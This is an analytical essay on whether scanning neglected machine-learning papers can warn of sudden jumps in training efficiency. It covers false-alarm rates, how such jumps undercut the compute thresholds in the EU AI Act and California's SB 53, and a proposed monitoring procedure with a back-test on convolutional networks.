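A broad search of old papers is probably a poor way to get warning of the next jump. If one neglected paper in a thousand returns to use, even a good screen raises about 60 false alarms for every paper it correctly flags, and few revived techniques cause a jump. Keeping a short list of techniques, recording what stopped each one, and checking whether that obstacle has been removed is more promising. Reports from AI companies could reveal a jump more directly, but companies have only recently begun to publish suitable figures.

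### The case for scanning

Old papers are mostly public, so an outsider can search them without any company's cooperation. At $1 per million tokens, a language model can read 10,000 papers of 15,000 tokens each for $150. Even a year's warning could give regulators time to change a rule, or evaluators time to prepare tests.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory horizon scanning, the search for issues nobody has identified yet, from issue-centred scanning, the search for further signs of issues already on a list. Searching through thousands of dormant papers is exploratory, while tracking a known technique until a suitable chip or dataset appears is issue-centred and takes far less reading.

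### What a jump would do to compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model adversarially, secure it and report serious incidents.

A jump in efficiency weakens this rule because a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. After a tenfold gain, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that used to need 10^25, but the presumption would not cover it. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $3 an hour, training would cost about $2 million instead of $21 million, so many more developers could afford it.

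The table compares gains of different sizes with ordinary progress in algorithms, using the lower of the two estimates given earlier, 3.5-fold a year.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Compute needed to match an old run of 10^25 FLOP | Time for ordinary progress to have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (delta-rule memory) | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 months |
| 2 (mixture of experts) | 5 × 10^24 | 7 months |
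| 10 (roughly, the first reasoning models) | 10^24 | 1.8 years |
| 100 (invented) | 10^23 | 3.7 years |

Over two years, ordinary progress at this rate multiplies efficiency by 12, more than a tenfold jump would. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar trend in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date even if no old technique is revived. Frequent reviews would help account for both ordinary progress and sudden jumps from revivals.

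It is unclear how often the EU will review its threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the European Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold seems to have stayed at 10^25 since then. The amendments described in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, deal with other problems, such as missing technical standards.

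The threshold now has consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Bertuzzi's article raises the opposite worry, that the rule will cover too many models, since tens of them were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Raising the threshold would fix that, but more efficient models would then fall below it after a jump. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model, and could make good use of a warning about a revived technique.

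California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, excluding models below that threshold was one of the changes lawmakers made to meet opponents' concerns. Forum user backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (December 2026) that Anthropic had said most of its frontier models were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement was about most of the models released that year, so the largest could have used more. Either way, some models close to the frontier may already fall below California's threshold.

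### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a screen examines 10,000 dormant papers, of which one in a thousand describes a technique that will be revived. The screen flags 80% of those papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

1. Ten papers will return, and the screen flags 8 of them.
2. Of the other 9,990 papers, it flags about 500.
3. Only 8 of its 508 flags are right, or 1.6%.

None of the eight revivals counted earlier clearly brought a jump, so assuming that one revival in ten does is generous. Even on that assumption, the 508 flags would contain 0.8 jumps on average, and a forecaster who picked one flag at random would have about a 1 in 630 chance of finding a jump.

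The rate of one in a thousand comes from van Raan and Winnink's study of medical papers and measures rises in citations, not in use, so the right rate for AI techniques could be quite different. The next table varies the inputs.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Screen catches every return | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
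| Screen wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| One paper in 100 returns | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| One in 100 returns, and 1% wrongly flagged | 80 | 99 | 45% |

Catching more of the old papers whose techniques will return hardly improves a scan. Starting with a better list of candidates, or rejecting bad ones more reliably, helps much more. This favours beginning with techniques that have a known obstacle and some recent sign of progress, although nobody has measured how often such techniques return.

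People would also struggle to review 508 flags. Probasco and Schoeberl judged that their experts could consider at most 20 research clusters, and 508 is about 25 times that many. Wintle and colleagues report that Antarctic scientists needed a 75-person workshop to cut about 1,000 proposed research questions to 80.

### When a scan could pay

Forecasters could do some of this sorting by experiment. Suppose a trial of each flagged technique costs $2,000, again catches 80% of those that will return, and wrongly passes 5% of the others. Testing all 508 would cost about $1 million and leave 6 correct flags and 25 false alarms, so about 20% of the remaining flags would be correct. If one in ten returning techniques causes a jump, the scan would cost about $1.6 million for each jump it finds.

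This is little money for a government or a large AI company, but a warning is worth paying for only if someone acts on it. If there is a 10% chance that someone will, acting on the warning must be worth at least $16 million to whoever receives it. Wintle and colleagues note that follow-up is probably less likely when researchers run a scan that no decision-maker asked for.

The trial's assumed accuracy is a bigger problem than its cost. Old techniques often fail for reasons unrelated to their main idea, such as a poor choice of gate function. If the trial catches only 20% of the techniques that will return, the scan produces fewer than two correct flags alongside 25 false alarms, and the cost per jump rises to about $6 million. A scan is therefore most likely to be worth its cost when it covers a narrow area, the tests are reliable, and a regulator or evaluator has agreed in advance to use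 the results.

### Objections to scanning

AI companies already have a strong reason to search old papers, since a cheaper training method could save them a lot of money. They do try old ideas, as DeepSeek and Qwen did when they tested N-gram tables. An outside scan is therefore unlikely to find many good methods that every company has missed. It could still help outsiders learn about improvements that companies have found but have little reason to announce, though asking the companies may work better.

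Small tests can miss gains that appear only with more compute. Testing at two or more sizes partly solves this. Even with very small models, Gundlach and colleagues could see that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, while some other changes, such as switching between two standard methods of updating the weights, gave a nearly constant gain.

Such tests would still have missed the Chinchilla recipe if they had stopped at 10^20 FLOP, where the recipe made little difference. At the chip prices assumed above, a run costs about $2,100 at 10^21 FLOP and $21,000 at 10^22. A monitor could afford several of the larger runs for each of a dozen techniques, but would be unlikely to afford them for 500.

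Scanning old literature looks easier in hindsight than it is, because stories about forgotten papers are nearly always about papers that turned out to matter. To show convincingly that scanning works, forecasters would need a record of forecasts made before the outcomes were known, including forecasts about techniques that were never revived.

### Could a published list speed up capabilities?

A public list of promising old techniques could help developers build more capable AI. The papers are already public, but knowing which few to try would save a developer time. The danger depends on how good the list is. A raw list of 508 papers with 8 correct flags would help a well-funded company very little, but a list of six techniques with working code and evidence that their advantage grows with scale could help a lot.

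Some proposals for international agreements assume that publishing better algorithms is safe because inspectors would watch every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that inspection would no longer work if strong models need only 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size takes about 8,000 of the chips described above for a year. A tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce that to 800 chips, a cluster much harder for inspectors to notice. The argument comes from a short forum post and depends on how much compute the strongest models need, but it shows how a published jump could make inspection harder.

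A monitor could publish its method, its failures and its overall success rate while sharing detailed positive results only with regulators and trusted evaluators. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of a private forecast, to prove later that the forecast was genuine. The hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. Keeping results private means fewer outside researchers can check the tests. Publishing weak or doubtful results openly probably does more good than harm.

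### Other ways to watch for a revival

Scanning has three main rivals.

| Method | Source of warning | Possible lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning old papers | a neglected method that looks promising | years | very many false alarms |
| Watching complements | a new chip, dataset or piece of software | one to three years | often helps many techniques at once |
| Reading open-weight model reports | a controlled test in a modern model | months to a year or more | misses methods used only by closed companies |
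| Asking companies | a gain in the company's own training runs | perhaps months before release | depends on full and honest reporting |

Delta-rule memory shows how the middle two can work together. A monitor who knew that slow processing on graphics chips was limiting it could have noticed the faster way to compute it published in 2024, about a year before Kimi Linear and two before Kimi K3. The monitor could then have concluded from the modest gain measured in the Kimi Linear paper that the revival alone was unlikely to cause a jump. Much of this evidence was in recent papers, and reading Widrow and Hoff's 1960 work would have added little.

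Closed companies are harder to follow, but they have begun to publish more. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If a company also published the compute behind each model, outsiders could estimate its efficiency. On the scaling curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to full attention, a loss 5% below the expected value at equal compute corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 2.6 times. The comparison would have to use the same text and measure loss in the same way.

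Pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan points out. A monitor who tracked only this loss would have missed the gain from the first reasoning models, the largest measured gain from an old family of methods in recent years. Monitors would also need benchmark scores and the compute used in every stage of training.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None directly measures unexpected gains in efficiency. A simple addition would be to report any change that cuts the compute needed for a fixed result to a third or less of what the company had forecast. If efficiency ordinarily improves 3.5-fold a year, that threshold equals more than ten months of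 progress, so minor improvements would not trigger a report.

Someone would have to check these reports, since a company might prefer to hide a valuable method. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as a law that has companies disclose evidence about risks and lets government bodies verify it. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to what its own risk teams have. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that go further, including independent testing throughout training and wider reporting of safety incidents. A duty to report efficiency gains would fit well with these measures, though an efficiency gain is not a safety incident.

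Reporting should include models that a company uses only internally, because a revived method will probably appear in those models first. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act may already cover them. If so, the European Commission might be able to learn about a jump in capability before it reaches any product.

### A workable procedure

A small team could combine these methods as follows.

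1. Choose a narrow area, such as memory in language models. Wintle and colleagues mention a US Forest Service project that had to narrow its subject from natural resources and the environment to forests.
2. List the old techniques in that area, including unpromising ones. For each, write down what stopped it, the evidence for that explanation, and an observable sign that the obstacle has fallen.
3. Check for those signs every few months in chip announcements, software releases, datasets and open-weight model reports.
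4. When an obstacle falls, test the technique at two or more sizes against a well-tuned rival with the same compute. Try several settings before rejecting it.
5. Record a forecast with a measure, a date and a probability. Give separate probabilities for a return to wide use and for a jump.
6. Score every forecast when its date arrives, including those about techniques that nobody revived.

The list might start with entries like these.

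| Technique | Recorded obstacle | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | run slowly on current chips | fast chip code, or a chip that suits them |
| Evolution strategies | need more data than standard reinforcement learning | a win over GRPO on several tasks at equal compute |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | train slowly and do worse on language | a win over ordinary networks on language at equal compute |

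For step 5, the team could use a method from conservation that Wintle and colleagues describe. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues anonymously and score everyone's suggestions. They then investigate shortlisted issues outside their own specialities, discuss them at a workshop, and score them again in private. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous researcher to dominate, and investigation by non-specialists may help when specialists have already dismissed an old technique. Probasco and Schoeberl report that past forecasting efforts generally did better when they combined data with human judgement.

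The Brier score is a standard way to score the forecasts. It equals (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a revival a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, so the team would need dozens of forecasts.

### Would it have worked for convolutional networks?

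A fair historical test must use only what was public at each date. For convolutional networks, the record might have developed like this.

| Date | Public evidence | Reasonable entry |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2008 | banks had used the networks to read cheques; researchers had run neural networks on graphics chips | useful on small images, unproven on realistic photographs |
| End of 2010 | ImageNet's contest offered about 1.2 million labelled photographs; plain backpropagation on graphics chips had set a record on digits | data and computing obstacles falling, so run a test |
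| End of 2011 | DanNet had won contests on Chinese handwriting and traffic signs | raise the probability of a return to mainstream vision |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet won ImageNet | score the forecast |

The procedure could plausibly have given one or two years' warning, but that depends on what obstacle the team had recorded. In 2008 many researchers thought that deep networks first needed unsupervised training, and others worried about local minima. A team that recorded either explanation would have been watching for the wrong sign, although the 2010 result on digits should have made it reconsider. The idea that the networks mainly lacked labelled photographs and computing power is much easier to accept now than it was then.

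A test in 2011 could also have given the wrong answer. A small group could have run the experiment, since the AlexNet team trained its network in five or six days on two graphics chips. But the team found that without dropout, a method that Hinton's group did not publish until July 2012, the network memorised too much of its training data. Monitors who ran the test without dropout might have dismissed convolutional networks a year before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition.

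The size of the improvement would have been even harder to predict. If the winning ImageNet error had fallen by 9% again, as it did in 2011, it would have been 23.6% in 2012, far above AlexNet's 16.4%. DanNet's much larger lead on traffic signs would have suggested that a convolutional network could achieve a lower error than AlexNet did, but nobody knew how well that result would carry over to ordinary photographs.

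Anyone who chooses a 2011 probability now already knows who won, so hindsight will bias the estimate. Hindsight also biases the choice of case, because convolutional networks are famous for having returned. A proper back-test would list every technique in, say, a machine-learning textbook from 2000, use only papers from before 2009 to identify what was holding each one back, and count the false alarms as well as the successes.
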